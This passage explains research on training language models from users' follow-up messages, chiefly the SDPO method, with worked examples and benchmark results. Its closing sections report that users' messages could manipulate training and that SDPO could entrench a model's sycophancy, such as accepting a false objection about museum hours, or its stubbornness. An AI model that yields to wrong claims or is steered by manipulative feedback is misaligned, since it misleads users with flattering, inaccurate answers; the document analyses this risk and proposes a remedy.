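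For mathematics, the researchers had no suitable real conversations, so they simulated users who wrote comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". These comments were based on people's step-by-step marking of 10,000 faulty solutions. Training on the resulting revisions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Because people had already found the errors, the result shows the effect of accurate feedback, whereas ordinary users would sometimes object to correct steps.

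### Learning from the next message directly

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that does not require writing a revised answer. SDPO uses the user's next message to determine which parts of the original answer to make more or less likely.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to "Is water wet?", and the model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user objects: "I said YES or NO only." The model then calculates the probability of each token in its original reply twice, once as before and once with the objection added to the prompt. The training signal for a token is

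signal = log(probability with the user's next message ÷ probability without it)

Suppose the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 40%, but gives it 2% when the prompt includes the user's objection. The signal is ln(0.02 ÷ 0.40), or about −3, so training makes the comma less likely the next time a user asks for a one-word answer. The probability of "YES" would barely change, so its signal would be near zero. CIGAsk uses a similar calculation to reward useful clarifying questions, but with the probability of a known correct answer instead of the model's earlier answer.

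The researchers trained four models on about 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat. WildFeedback's creators had selected the roughly 3% of WildChat conversations that showed signs of feedback, such as complaints or requests for revision. To test whether this selection mattered, the researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations.

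| Qwen3-8B | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, and chance could explain some of them. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. Random conversations did little harm, possibly because messages unrelated to the previous answer have little effect in SDPO. When a user asked for an email and then asked "What is 27*4?", the signal was close to zero throughout the email.

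SDPO raised Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 46.1. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model to imitate the logged answers, which came from older GPT models, its score fell to 18.9, so the models trained with SDPO were not simply copying those answers.

SDPO can also adapt a model to one person. The tests used simulated users with fixed preferences, such as short and casual answers. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the adapted Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones. Real users are less consistent, so a model would probably learn more slowly from their messages.

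Neither way of choosing conversations checks whether users were right. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO does not by itself distinguish benign feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. Honest mistakes are also a problem because the training signal depends on how the model responds to the user. If a user wrongly objects that the museum is closed on Mondays and the model accepts the objection, "it opens at ten" becomes less probable and training discourages a correct answer. If the model ignores a correct objection, the probabilities barely change and it learns little. SDPO could therefore make a model's sycophancy or stubbornness in one conversation persist in later ones, and the benchmarks in the table would probably not reveal this.

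One possible remedy is to add more to the prompt that contains the user's next message. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that it could also include principles for interpreting feedback. For instance, a developer could add the museum's current listing and tell the model to accept what users say about their own wishes but check their factual claims against the listing. The signal would then depend on the listing as well as on what the user said.
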